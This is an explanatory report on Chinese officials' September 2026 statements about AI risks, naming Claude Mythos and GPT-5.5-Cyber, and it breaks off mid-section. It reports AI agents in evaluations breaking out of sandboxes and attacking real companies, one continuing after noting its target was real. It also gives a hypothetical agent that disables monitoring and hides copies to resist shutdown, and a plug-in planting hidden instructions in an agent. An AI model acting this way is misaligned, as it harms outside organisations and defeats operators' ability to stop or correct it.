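# How Chinese officials described US AI models as a security risk in September 2026

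## The institutions, the terms and the order of events

In September 2026 Chinese officials made public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), several of them aimed at the United States. The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, named two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new cyber threat to China. China's internet regulator warned of models escaping control, a standards committee published new guidance on AI risks, and the Foreign Ministry rejected American calls to slow AI development. The two governments also held talks on AI in New York that month.

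The statements contain three different charges: that American models help attackers break into computer systems, that AI models from any country may escape the control of the people who run them, and that the United States monopolises the technology and uses its lead to hold other countries back. Each charge needs its own evidence, which readers can weigh only once they know who was speaking and what their terms mean.

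### The ministry, the regulator and the standards committee

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry. The leadership created it in 1983 by merging the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department. According to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025), its work covers counter-intelligence, some domestic surveillance and foreign intelligence, including cyber-operations. Comparisons with the CIA are only partly accurate, because the MSS began as a domestic service and has kept that focus. It began that way partly out of fear that foreign spies would exploit China's economic opening.

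The ministry also has a reputation for hacking. Greitens notes that it is believed to have links to Salt Typhoon, the group behind a breach of major American telecoms companies that US authorities announced in 2024. Beijing routinely denies such operations. Because foreign governments accuse his ministry of hacking, the minister is not a neutral source on AI-assisted hacking, though his staff presumably have expertise in the subject.

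The MSS reports to the Party's top political-legal body (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen became that body's secretary-general in 2018, before he took over the ministry. His ties to Xi Jinping date from 2002 to 2007, when he was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province. A reform in 2016 and 2017 put local state security bureaus, which had answered partly to provincial leaders, under the ministry's own hierarchy.

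The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and public AI services. It started in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes it as both regulator and censor, and says its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Translators at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explain in their introduction to the CAC's *General Secretary Xi Jinping's Introduction to Important Ideology* that "Cyberspace Administration of China" is the public title that an office of the Party's Central Committee uses as a government regulator. That office serves a commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs. The China scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the commission brings together the heads of all the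 important Party and state bodies, as well as the central bank.

The CAC showed how far its powers reach in July 2021, when it opened its first cybersecurity review, of the ride-hailing company DiDi. The review began two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, and the CAC stopped the company from registering new users while it lasted. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts the case, in which the CAC cited unspecified data and national security risks. The CAC also publishes the magazine *China Cyberspace*, which carried an article by the intelligence minister.

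TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is a standards body. On 14 September it issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (Framework 3.0), following versions in 2024 and 2025. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 issued the document and organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Some reports, including Martin's, less precisely credit the CAC with the release. The drafters came from research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, so the CAC clearly influenced the text. Which body issued it matters because a standards committee's framework does not bind companies in the way that a CAC regulation would.

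### How much weight each kind of statement carries

Chen's article of 13 September ran under his name and both his titles, Party secretary of the ministry and minister (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). That makes it a considered statement by the head of the ministry, which carries much more weight than an aide's commentary or a stray remark in an interview. Chen regularly writes signed articles, and usually publishes one in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, for National Security Education Day on 15 April. Such articles repeat many set phrases from the leadership, so the specific parts deserve the most attention, and naming two foreign products is about as specific as these articles get.

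However, a signed article doesn't change any rules, and Chen runs only one ministry. Greitens describes how, while Premier Li Qiang and senior economic officials were stressing China's openness at the China Development Forum, the MSS warned on social media about the espionage risks of foreign consultancies. She sees two possible explanations, poor coordination or a willingness to contradict other officials in public. Either way, an MSS text is weak evidence of what other ministries think. Chen's article is slightly stronger evidence than most MSS texts because a second agency chose to print it.

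At a press briefing, officials state their agency's position and take questions. Their statements are not legally binding, but AI companies have good reason to listen to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), because they must put a public-facing service through a government security review and register it before launch.

Framework 3.0 is guidance, not law, as Martin says, but the same review gives it some force. Reviewers may well draw on its list of risks, which the CAC helped to shape, so a company that has ignored the list may have trouble in the review.

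A Foreign Ministry answer is a spokesperson's reply to a journalist, who has usually picked the subject. It is a good guide to the position China takes towards other governments, but not to how China will regulate AI at home, which is not the ministry's job.

Government white papers are the best source for doctrine. *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025) describes Chinese white papers as public communication tools that signal policy. In May 2025 the government published one on national security, *China's National Security in the New Era*, with the Chinese and English texts side by side. It largely explains why a spy chief writes about AI.

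### Why AI is a matter for an intelligence ministry

On 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission, Xi proposed what is now officially translated as the "holistic approach to national security". (Other translators write "overall national security outlook" or "comprehensive state security concept".) This approach extends security well beyond defence against armies and spies. In the white paper, the government lists twenty domains, including finance, food, the deep sea and the polar regions. Artificial intelligence and data come last, with a note that the scope will keep changing as the country develops. The government also insists that it opposes "over-securitization", or treating everything as a security question, but its list seems to leave little out.

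A bureaucracy implements the doctrine. Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, and commissions at lower levels meet two or three times a year to review decisions from above and hear reports from the relevant agencies. Wuthnow (2022) told a US congressional commission that the agendas of these lower-level commissions have included food security and public health.

Political security ranks highest of the twenty domains. The white paper uses the term to mean the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means above all the Communist Party's hold on government and the socialist system. The paper also requires officials to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones.

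That rule lets the MSS involve itself in almost any subject. A flood of cheap machine-written rumours on social media becomes a political security problem once officials decide it could damage the Party's standing, and a matter for the MSS in particular if they suspect foreign involvement. According to Greitens, Xi's concept as a whole stresses the links between threats from abroad and unrest at home, especially foreign subversion and infiltration, which the leadership created the MSS to deal with.

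Chen had claimed AI as part of his field well before 2026. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, from April 2024, he called political security the "lifeline" of national security and listed AI with biology and data among the "non-traditional" risks that the state must control. He then described the work of the state security organs as five struggles, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. AI-written propaganda fits under subversion, and AI-assisted theft of secrets fits under espionage.

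Chen included resistance to foreign sanctions and supply-chain cutoffs in the struggle against hegemony, along with China's drive to master key technologies by itself. Chinese statements on AI often use a related phrase, technological hegemony (技术霸权), to accuse a country of using its technical lead and export controls to hold others back. Objecting to American export controls is therefore part of the intelligence ministry's duties as Chen describes them, though it may look like trade policy. His September 2026 article starts from the same doctrine. In its first paragraph, he calls on readers to "unwaveringly implement a holistic approach to national security", in the English version by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

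### Safety, security, misuse and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in safety from accidents, and "security", as in protection from enemies. The official translators of the white paper wrote "the people's safety" in one place, "political security" in another, and "AI safety and security" when the subject was AI. TC260's document and Chen's article both use *anquan*, but English speakers know the first as a *safety* framework and the second as a call for a *security* barrier, which makes them sound as if they concern separate subjects. An English headline about Chinese "AI safety" may therefore concern faulty software, foreign hackers or political rumours.

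It is more reliable to sort the statements by where the harm comes from. Misuse is harm that people cause with an AI system that does what they ask. Martin reports a recent example from Anthropic, which described a Chinese-speaking group that used its Claude model to look for weaknesses in software. The group found several "zero-day" flaws, which the maker does not yet know about, in a major security product. According to Anthropic, two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic called the project "autonomous", but this means only that the software carried out many steps without help towards the goal its users had set.

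Loss of control (失控) occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools and software, to make its servers run faster. The agent finds that a monitoring program slows the servers down and switches the program off. It has also started copies of itself on machines the engineers do not know about, so the work continues after they order it to stop.

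The two can overlap, for instance if a criminal releases an agent and then cannot stop it, but they require different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen its customers, block dangerous requests or offer a powerful model only to people it trusts. These measures help little if the model itself acts outside its limits. That risk requires testing before release, containment and a shutdown that works.

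Measures to prevent misuse also draw the charge of technological hegemony. A closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer, is easier to keep from both criminals and China than an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An American company that limits access to a model with strong hacking capabilities may be taking a prudent precaution against misuse, but the decision can look like monopoly to Beijing.

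### The order of events

- **May 2026:** Xi Jinping and US President Donald Trump meet in Beijing and agree to start government talks on AI.
- **1 September:** The CAC holds a press briefing that deals with AI risks.
- **13 September:** *China Cyberspace* publishes Chen Yixin's article on its WeChat account.
- **14 September:** TC260 issues Framework 3.0 in Jinan, and the Foreign Ministry responds to American calls to slow AI development.
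- **20 September:** Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI in New York.
- **24 September:** Xi and Trump meet in Washington.

Four of the six entries fall within twelve days, partly because of earlier plans. TC260 has issued a version of its framework every year since 2024 and released this one at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, so the text was almost certainly in preparation long before Chen's article came out the day before the release. The New York talks go back to the May agreement, which the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University describes as a decision to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The agencies may still have coordinated, but the dates alone can't show it. That would require a statement from one agency that refers to another's.

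## The cyberspace regulator's briefing of 1 September

The CAC made the first of the September statements at a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week, a public-awareness campaign about online safety. Ten departments ran the campaign in 2026, including the Party's propaganda department and the education ministry, according to Xinhua's *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026). Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, set out five risks from AI at the press conference.

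State television reported her remarks, and other outlets, including the local news site 太原新闻网 (Taiyuan News), reprinted them under the title *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*. The business outlet 界面 (Jiemian, 2026) posted the same text under that title at 11:24 that morning. Wang is a senior official but not one of the agency's leaders, and she announced no new rules in these remarks.

### Faults in the technology itself

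Wang began with weaknesses that she said are hard to remove. Deep-learning systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so engineers often can't tell why a system gave a particular answer or quickly find the fault when it goes wrong. Tiny changes to the input can produce a wrong result. Training data from many sources may also contain prejudices, introduced deliberately or by accident, which the model then repeats. Wang concluded that these faults seriously limit the use of AI wherever mistakes have major consequences.

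This is the least political of her five points. It applies to Chinese and American models alike, and few researchers would dispute it.

### Hacking ability and loss of control

The next risk she described combined two separate dangers, starting with hacking. Some of the most advanced models, she said, have become much better at finding flaws in software, which makes attacks easier and defence harder. Security teams have traditionally repaired flaws as people discovered them and used fixed rules to block known kinds of attack. Wang argued that this approach no longer works against these models. A model that finds new flaws quickly leaves less time for repairs, and its attacks may not match any of the rules.

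This part mainly warns about misuse, since easier attacks matter most if somebody wants to carry them out. It is also a little one-sided, because the same skill helps defenders. *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (Yu and Lai, 2026) describes Chinese security companies that use AI to find the holes in a client's systems before an attacker does. It also reports that Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, told a forum during the Week that AI-driven attacks had become a "key variable" in national cybersecurity. Concern about hacking therefore extended above Wang Lihong's bureau in the agency.

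She then turned to loss of control, saying that a series of incidents had recently come to light at several "technology giants". In safety evaluations, she said, AI agents had escaped their sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), evaded safety limits and attacked live systems that outside organisations use for their business. She called for high vigilance against "extreme" loss of control.

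Joining the two points makes some sense, because a model without hacking skills can't do much damage to outside systems if it leaves a test environment, and the incidents happened during tests of those skills. But someone who hears the points together could easily conclude that criminals had obtained the models and used them to attack companies, when no criminals were involved in the incidents the companies had disclosed.

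### What the American companies reported

Wang didn't name the technology giants, but by 1 September three American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had disclosed incidents that fit her description.

OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. It said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company later published a technical report, which Axios covered on 26 August in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had also entered OpenAI's internal systems.

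The news prompted Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The reviewers found three incidents in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine and tell the model to break in and find it. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using.

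The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after noting in its written reasoning that the target was a real company. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then returned to the view that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped attacking. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure (a mistake in how people set up and ran the tests) than to an alignment failure (a model not behaving as its developers intend).

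On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two further cases, separate from the Hugging Face breach. At Irregular, a model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The tester had again left a connection open by mistake. The other case was at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another laboratory's models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. OpenAI blamed both the testers' arrangements and the growing capability of recent models.

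Meta followed a day later, confirming that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Anthropic revised its earlier assessment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August. The company still described a failure of operational security, but added two alignment problems. Its models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It was still the evening of 31 August in California when Jiemian posted Wang's remarks, so she is unlikely to have taken the new assessment into account.

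Two more disclosures came after the briefing. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in a test that Irregular ran, according to Willison. Unless Wang had private information, Google was not one of the technology giants she mentioned.

### How far the incidents support the warning

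Wang's summary is broadly accurate, but it makes the incidents sound more alike than they were. Her remark about getting around sandboxes fits the Hugging Face case. In Meta's case and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, someone had left the connection open, a distinction Reuters drew on 5 August. Wang also left out two facts that the term "safety evaluation" does little to convey to the public: the testers had told the models to hack something, and the developers' usual safeguards against hacking were often switched off so that the tests would show what the models could do.

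The incidents weren't independent. Irregular's tests feature in the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in one of OpenAI's, so there were fewer separate containment failures than the number of companies suggests. The number of companies is better evidence about how the models behave, because models from several developers attacked real systems when they were able to.

Whether to call this "loss of control" depends on the definition. Researchers at Tsinghua University found no established definition for AI in Chinese writing when they compiled their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). (TC260 defined the term in Framework 3.0, two weeks after Wang spoke.)

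The models went beyond the limits the testers had intended. It is less clear that people were unable to stop them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and the British institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. But the earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July disclosure dated from April, and people can't stop a model until they notice what it is doing.

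Anthropic's assessment of 9 September gives Wang's warning more support than the company's July account did. The company withdrew its earlier judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. Its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One kind of monitoring software would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences, but the company's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

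But the researchers found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing, worked together, or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. "Extreme" loss of control suggests something worse, such as a model that resists its operators' attempts to stop it. Wang reasonably presented this as a danger to guard against, not as something that had already happened.

Some Americans had drawn similar conclusions before she spoke. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal testing standards and containment requirements. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the same broader risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about.

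Wang mentioned no incidents at Chinese companies. There may have been none, or none may have become public. The American cases were public largely because the companies had disclosed them, so they are weak evidence of which country's models are safer.

### Agents and misuse

Wang then said AI is moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Her example was OpenClaw, an AI agent that became a craze in early 2026. It has extensive permissions on its user's computer, so it can run commands and use files and tools across networks. She added that many of the "skills", or plug-ins, that people install to extend such agents had proved unsafe.

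Wang spoke of AI "acting autonomously", but the harm she described comes from outsiders who take over an agent. Suppose an accountant installs a plug-in for sorting invoices, and its author has hidden an instruction in it to copy the client list. The agent already has permission to open the files, so the author can steal the list without a password. She also warned that attackers could use an agent as a stepping stone into a closed network, or as a "broiler chicken" (肉鸡), Chinese hackers' slang for a hijacked computer.

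The government had already begun to respond in May, when the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. Yu and Lai report that the three bodies called for security standards for every stage from development to maintenance, and for a way to share warnings about weak points in the supply chain.

Under her fourth heading, misuse, Wang said that people can use AI to spread illegal or misleading information. She also said that AI makes it easier to enter ethically sensitive fields of research such as biology and genetics, and that it is changing the economy in ways that reduce demand for some traditional kinds of labour.

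This grouping is odd, because a company that replaces its clerks with software is using the software as intended, not misusing it. Wang had also put AI-assisted hacking, a clear example of misuse, in the same paragraph as loss of control. Her headings therefore do not reliably show whether the danger comes from people or from the AI system itself.

### The charge of technological hegemony

Wang's last risk was the conduct of governments. The AI industry depends on a worldwide division of labour, she said, but "individual countries" (个别国家) practise "technological hegemony". She accused them of using export controls and other unilateral measures to build barriers in the supply chain. She also said they use their influence over public opinion to "concoct" false test reports on large models and smear other countries' technology, and use their advantage in training data to spread their values.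 She said all this widens the "governance gap", presumably the gap between countries that can shape the rules for AI and countries that can't.

She almost certainly meant the United States above all, though she didn't name it, since Chinese officials regularly make this charge against Washington. The vague plural lets the regulator make the accusation without causing a diplomatic incident at a public-awareness event, and it could also cover American allies.

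The three accusations differ in how easy they are to check. Export controls are a matter of public record, but the two governments disagree about whether they are meant to protect national security or hold China back. Wang gave no example of a false test report, so that accusation can't be checked. Unwelcome results don't make a report false, though a tester can treat a foreign model unfairly, for instance by comparing an old version of it with the newest American one.

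The accusation about values has a plausible mechanism, since a model learns from its training text, and text from one culture may make that culture's assumptions seem normal. This could happen without a government plan, and Wang offered no evidence of one. China is also building up its own supply of training text. During the Week, organisers released version 4.0 of a collection of Chinese internet writing, which Xinhua describes as trusted data for training models. The collection holds 120 gigabytes, while a leading model is trained on many terabytes.

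The passage on values is also where Wang came closest to discussing political security. Chen's article was more direct, listing a threat to the security of the political regime among six risks (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Wang kept her complaint about hegemony separate from her warning about hacking and loss of control. She did not claim that Washington was using the new models against China or was to blame for what they did in tests.

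## State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article of 13 September

Twelve days after Wang's briefing, her agency's magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who did name American products. In the title, Chen calls for a "security barrier" (安全屏障) for AI and for the technology's healthy and orderly development. He begins with eight points of guidance from Xi Jinping, sets out six risks and ends with proposals. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported on the article that evening.

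### Xi's guidance

Chen opens by saying that AI has become the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between major powers. He quotes Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing AI. Caixin's summary line under the headline links the article to the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030, and its plans to modernise the national security system.

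Chen then asks his readers to study eight aspects of what Xi has said about AI since the Party congress of 2012. In Cowhig's translation, the list begins with AI's strategic position, which is that AI belongs in overall national planning because progress in it spills over into other fields. On development policy, China should mobilise resources nationally, rely on itself and concentrate on practical uses, with innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". On values, AI should improve people's lives, for instance in education and healthcare.

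Xi had used very similar words for much of this at a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Such phrases reveal little about Chen's own views, but they limit what he can propose. A baseline is a minimum that developers must meet while they press ahead, so it gives him little reason to ask them to slow down. Cowhig points out that China plans to advance on all AI fronts despite the ministry's concerns. He cites "AI Plus", the Chinese cabinet's 2025 strategy for spreading AI through research, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation.

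Xi emphasized the dangers of AI more in a speech on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He said AI should be a "trusted tool" that always stays under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026).

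That last request is in tension with Chen's article, which treats AI as a national security matter in six different ways. Chen could reply that Xi objects to using security as an excuse to restrict other countries, while China is only protecting itself. American officials defend their export controls similarly.

### Political security

Chen describes six AI risks, which concern political security, hacking, espionage and leaks, monopoly, social governance, and war. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the finance site JRJ, contains the Chinese wording of all six.

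Chen begins the passage on political security by saying that, by June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.) That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, which is longer than most novels. Few people exchange that much text with a chatbot, so companies and automated agents probably account for most of the traffic.

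The figures support Chen's claim that AI has spread quickly through Chinese life, but they do not measure the amount of hostile propaganda, the danger he goes on to describe. A foreign group could write rumours with a model that Chinese usage statistics do not cover.

According to Chen, "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and stir up antagonism. He says their tools include deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and "smart water armies" (智能水军). "Water army" is Chinese slang for people paid to flood websites with comments, and a smart water army uses software instead of people. Chen calls this public opinion warfare and cognitive warfare against China, and a direct threat to its political system and ideology.

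According to Cowhig, the fear is of persuasive, varied and apparently human talk that is cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale. Ten thousand comments that make the same point in different words look more like real public opinion than ten thousand copies of one comment, and they are much harder for a censor to find with a simple search.

The mechanism is therefore plausible, but Chen gives no example of such a campaign and names no country behind one. His categories are also broad enough to cover Chinese critics of the government. Officials could call an accurate story about a local scandal "harmful information" if it spread widely and embarrassed them.

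In an earlier article in the same magazine, Chen had already warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare and data leaks, and described online rumours as the most common hazard, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*.

### The sentence that names the two models

The passage on hacking is one long sentence that starts with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Chen describes as recent products of American technology companies. He gives them the Chinese names 神话 ("myth") and 赛博 (a transliteration of "cyber"). He presents them as evidence of a wider change, using the construction 以……为标志 ("with … as a sign" or "marked by").

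Chen says that AI technology in general is helping people find software flaws and write malicious programs much faster, and is making the results more useful as weapons. He sums up this new phase in three slogans. "Vulnerability industrialisation" means that finding flaws becomes more like factory production than skilled handwork. "Fully automated attack and defence" means that software carries out both without a person directing each step. "AI versus AI" describes the contest that results if both sides do this.

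Chen then mentions possible attackers for the first time. He writes that "some countries and organisations" can find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into attack paths and complete complicated hacking tasks. An attack path is a series of weaknesses that an intruder uses one after another. At a power company, for example, a flaw in the email server might let the intruder into the office network, where a badly stored password opens an engineer's account, and that account can reach the computers that control the grid. Each weakness might look minor by itself, so a tool that links them quickly is more dangerous than one that only lists them.

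Chen concludes that attacks now need much less skill and money, which creates serious risks for China's critical information infrastructure. Martin stresses that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and the Chinese wording supports this. Chen writes that the unnamed countries "possess" (具备) an ability, and his term for the result, 风险隐患, usually describes a hazard that has yet to cause harm. He also doesn't say that the United States is one of these countries, but most readers would infer it because he names two American products.

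The argument has a gap, because when some countries have this ability, hacking becomes cheaper only for people who can get the tools. The size of the threat therefore depends heavily on who has access to the two models and how good the models are.

Martin quotes the phrase "disruptive upgrade" from Chen's heading for this risk. All six headings have the same form. For example, AI "systematically" affects political security, "structurally" hits social governance and "fundamentally" transforms warfare. The word "disruptive" is therefore weak evidence that Chen considers hacking worse than the other dangers. He also mentions the two models by name, which is better evidence that he takes hacking seriously.

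Chinese security specialists had been discussing Mythos for months. At an internet security conference on 24 June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said the model put traditional security companies at an overwhelming disadvantage. He warned that without a new response China would face a "second one-way transparency", apparently meaning that outsiders would see the weaknesses in Chinese systems before the Chinese did. He concluded that China must have its own Mythos and find its own flaws first, Global Times reported in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (2026).

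Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to warn of the danger, but Chinese companies were already acting on it. At the conference, security companies, technology suppliers and infrastructure operators launched a joint programme called 磐石之盾, roughly "Rock Shield", covering chips, operating systems, databases and cloud computing. Global Times compared it to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which American companies use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. Chen was repeating a concern that specialists already shared, but his position as intelligence minister gave it more authority.

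### Espionage and leaks

Chen describes three ways AI can expose Chinese secrets. He writes that foreign intelligence agencies use automated web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also says careless Chinese users send sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. The third risk comes from "lobster" (龙虾), the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which he says have structural problems that let outsiders control a user's device remotely or obtain private information.

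Profiling is dangerous because it combines facts that are harmless on their own. An engineer's conference talk, a photograph of an office party and a list of patent applicants may all be public. Software that connects them could show a foreign intelligence service which laboratory is working on a military project and whom to approach there. Intelligence officers have long done this, but AI lets them cover far more people.

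Careless users can leak data without any foreign plot. If an official pastes a draft budget into a chatbot that runs on overseas servers, the document has left China even if no spy reads it. Chen says such behaviour has caused large-scale data leaks, but he gives no figures or cases. Employers can address the problem fairly simply by forbidding foreign products and supplying a domestic one.

The "lobster" example shows that Chen's worries about AI go beyond closed American models, since the code of these agents is open. Wang had described similar dangers on 1 September. Open code helps specialists find faults, but it doesn't protect an ordinary user who gives an agent control of a computer without understanding what it can do.

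### Export controls and closed ecosystems

Chen makes the charge of technological hegemony as a complaint about monopoly. He writes that "countries concerned" (有关国家), which he does not name, have built up an advantage in basic theory, model design and computing power and, in the name of national security, stop other countries from importing advanced equipment and improving their own technology. He says this divides the global supply chain and makes the development of AI more unequal.

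Chen lists four methods: entity lists, technology controls, the monopolisation of industry standards and "closed-source ecosystems". Exporters need a licence to sell certain goods to the foreign companies and institutes on an entity list. The best-known list is the US Commerce Department's, which includes many Chinese technology companies.

Chen gives no example of a monopolised standard. His inclusion of closed ecosystems is also questionable, because companies often keep their models closed for their own reasons, such as earning money or preventing misuse, even if a government welcomes the decision.

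This complaint is also in tension with Chen's warning about hacking. If Anthropic had published Claude Mythos for anyone to download, criminals and spies could have run it without supervision, and attacks would have become even easier. Chen does not discuss this tension. His two positions are consistent if he sees unequal access as the main danger. Americans can use the best tools to search for flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies depend on, and Chinese defenders can't use the same tools to find those flaws first. Zhou expresses much the same fear in the phrase about one-way transparency.

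Chinese state media also made a practical argument for open models. In *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), a commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily, Meng Fanzhe writes that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform's engineers could not use several closed models to analyse the attack code because of the models' safety limits. The engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

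This example shows a real drawback, since a filter that blocks hackers may also block the people investigating them. It doesn't show that open models make everyone safer overall, because attackers can download them too. China also has an interest in the argument. Martin reports that Chinese laboratories have become major supporters of open-weight models, and that analysts see this partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad.

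### Social governance and war

In the passage on social governance, Chen describes risks that don't involve a foreign enemy. He says that opaque algorithms and "poisoned" data, planted to mislead a model, may strengthen existing prejudices, and that misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust. He also says that automated decisions make it hard to determine who is responsible. If a city's software wrongly refuses a disabled man's claim for benefits, a city official may blame the software company, which may blame the city's data.

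Chen admits that China's laws, ethical rules and institutions often lag behind AI. This is the closest he comes to criticising his own government, though he blames the speed of the technology's development rather than any agency.

The final risk he describes is a change in the nature of war. He writes that whichever side uses algorithms to see more, judge better and strike more precisely will control the battlefield. His example is the US-Israeli war on Iran, in which he says AI helped combine intelligence, advise commanders, identify targets, support combat and influence what people believed. He says AI is moving from a "supporting role" to a "key role".

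Chen names no military system or company in this passage and gives no figures, so readers can't check the example in detail. He mentions Anthropic's technology only in the passage on hacking.

He also says nothing here about limiting military AI. If the side with better algorithms wins, the obvious lesson for a Chinese official is that China's armed forces need better ones. The passage therefore serves as an argument for developing military AI at least as well as it serves as a warning about it.

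### The measures Chen proposes

Chen wants closer coordination between government departments and stricter security reviews. He also calls for more research into how AI will develop, and proposes a platform for supervising AI security that would monitor risks and give early warning. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports these proposals but does not say which agency would run the platform.

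The CAC already leads the regulation of public AI services. Closer coordination between the CAC and the MSS could give the ministry more influence over the CAC's decisions, or it could mean little more than additional meetings.

The proposals follow Xi's July speech fairly closely, in which he asked for monitoring and early warning. Chen also calls for more work on the basic principles of AI and on key technologies, including chips and software. This is his main practical answer to export controls, because an entity list does less harm to a country that makes its own chips. It might also help against hacking if Chinese programmers can inspect and repair domestic software more easily. But domestic software has flaws too, and attackers with a strong model could search it for them as they do with foreign products.

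Chen also asks for faster progress on specific laws covering the research, development, use and supervision of AI. China already has some rules of this kind. Xinhua's July commentary mentions a revised Cybersecurity Law that covers AI, and separate regulations on deepfakes and generative AI. Meng also mentions rules for labelling AI-made content and a project to develop a mandatory national standard on the security of agents. The laws Chen wants would go further, but China Daily reports no timetable for them.

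On international policy, Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and calls for fair and open international rules. He describes AI as an "international public good", an idea that other Chinese officials discussed at greater length.

Chen treats Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly as a reason for China to strengthen itself. None of the measures that China Daily lists deals specifically with either model. He doesn't propose, for example, to negotiate limits on them with Washington or to seek access for Chinese defenders.

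### The loss-of-control reading

Some coverage could give readers the impression that Chen had warned of humans losing control of American models. The headline of *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, said that China was preparing for AI to break loose and was singling out Anthropic as a threat.

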